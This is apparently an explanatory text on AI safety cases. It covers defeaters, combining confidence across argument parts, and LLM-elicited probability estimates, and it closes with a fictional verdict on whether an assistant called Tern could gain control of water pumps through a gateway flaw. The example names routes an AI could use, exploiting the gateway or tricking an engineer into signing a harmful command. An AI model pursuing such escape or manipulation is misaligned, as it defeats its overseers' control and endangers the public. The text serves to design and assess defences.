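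People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may overlook defeaters. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend appointing challengers inside and outside the company to find faults. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

They also try to calculate overall confidence. The argument for the seven-day claim has seven parts, counting the assumptions, so a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the claim. That would be very hard to reach for some parts, such as the claim that executives will shut down a profitable system.

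Such totals can mislead, because splitting one vague step into three careful ones may improve an argument but can lower its total by adding more parts to doubt. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these calculations negatively and only one positively. The developers of Assurance 2.0 also think the totals mean little in themselves and are mainly useful for comparing arguments.

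The numbers that go into the calculation are also hard to get. Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely various defeaters were by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini to act as experts and revise their answers over several rounds. For example, the copies gave a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a system down. On 100 forecasting questions, this method was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. Its estimates for the defeaters also changed little when the researchers repeated the process. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

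An evaluator should state the success rate separately from their confidence in it. For example, they might be 80% confident that the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts. The same evidence would justify more confidence in the weaker claim that it succeeds in fewer than 5%.

### An example of a complete verdict

The company, model and figures in this example are fictional. Northfold Water's engineers use an AI assistant called Tern to maintain software on the office network. A gateway connects this network to the pumps and accepts only commands that an engineer has signed electronically.

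- Claim: Unless an engineer signs a command for it, Tern will gain control of the pumps in fewer than 1% of attempts. This covers Tern 2.4 with its code interpreter, its notes folder and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Tern has no internet access and no contact with other AI systems. Its users are Northfold's 40 engineers, and the claim assumes that none of them is deliberately helping it reach the pumps.

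- Required component: The ability to find and exploit a flaw in the gateway.

- Grounds for the requirement: Network staff traced every cable, scanned for wireless links and found no other connection to the pumps. Four outside testers then spent two weeks looking for ways in, and found only the alternative routes listed below. This was a thorough search, but it doesn't prove that there are no other routes.

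- Evidence of absence: Testers made 300 copies of the gateway and planted a different flaw in each, all easier to find than any flaw they knew of in the real one. Tern had one attempt at each copy and failed every time, which rules out success rates above 1% at 95% confidence. The testers had already fine-tuned Tern on older flaws. On easier practice gateways, its scores had stopped rising by 50 million tokens.

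- Confidence: At least 82%. Northfold is 95% confident that every route within the claim requires a flaw in the gateway, 90% confident that Tern would find and exploit one in fewer than 1% of attempts, and 97% confident that the real network matches this description. The doubts add up to 5% + 10% + 3% = 18%. The largest is that someone could build a better scaffold for Tern than the testers did.

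- Known alternative routes: Tern could trick an engineer into signing a harmful command. The claim doesn't cover this, so a second engineer has to confirm every command by phone. A contractor could also connect a laptop to both networks by mistake, so Northfold doesn't allow outside laptops in the pump rooms.

- Events that trigger a retest: The supplier updates Tern. Someone raises its token limit, gives it a new tool, or connects it to the internet or another AI system. Anyone discovers another route to the pumps, or the gateway's manufacturer announces a flaw. Any publicly available model solves a practice gateway that takes a skilled tester eight hours. After any of these events, Northfold disconnects Tern from the office network until the retest is complete.

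- Expiry date: 31 January 2027. The hardest practice gateway that Tern solved even once in 300 attempts takes a skilled tester 2 hours, while the easiest planted flaw in the main test takes 16. At 89 days per doubling, closing that gap would take 267 days from the date of issue, 1 October 2026. Northfold uses only half of that time, because the supplier might replace the model without notice and the 89-day trend comes from different tasks at a higher success rate. Half of 267 days would end on 11 February, which Northfold rounds back to the end of January.
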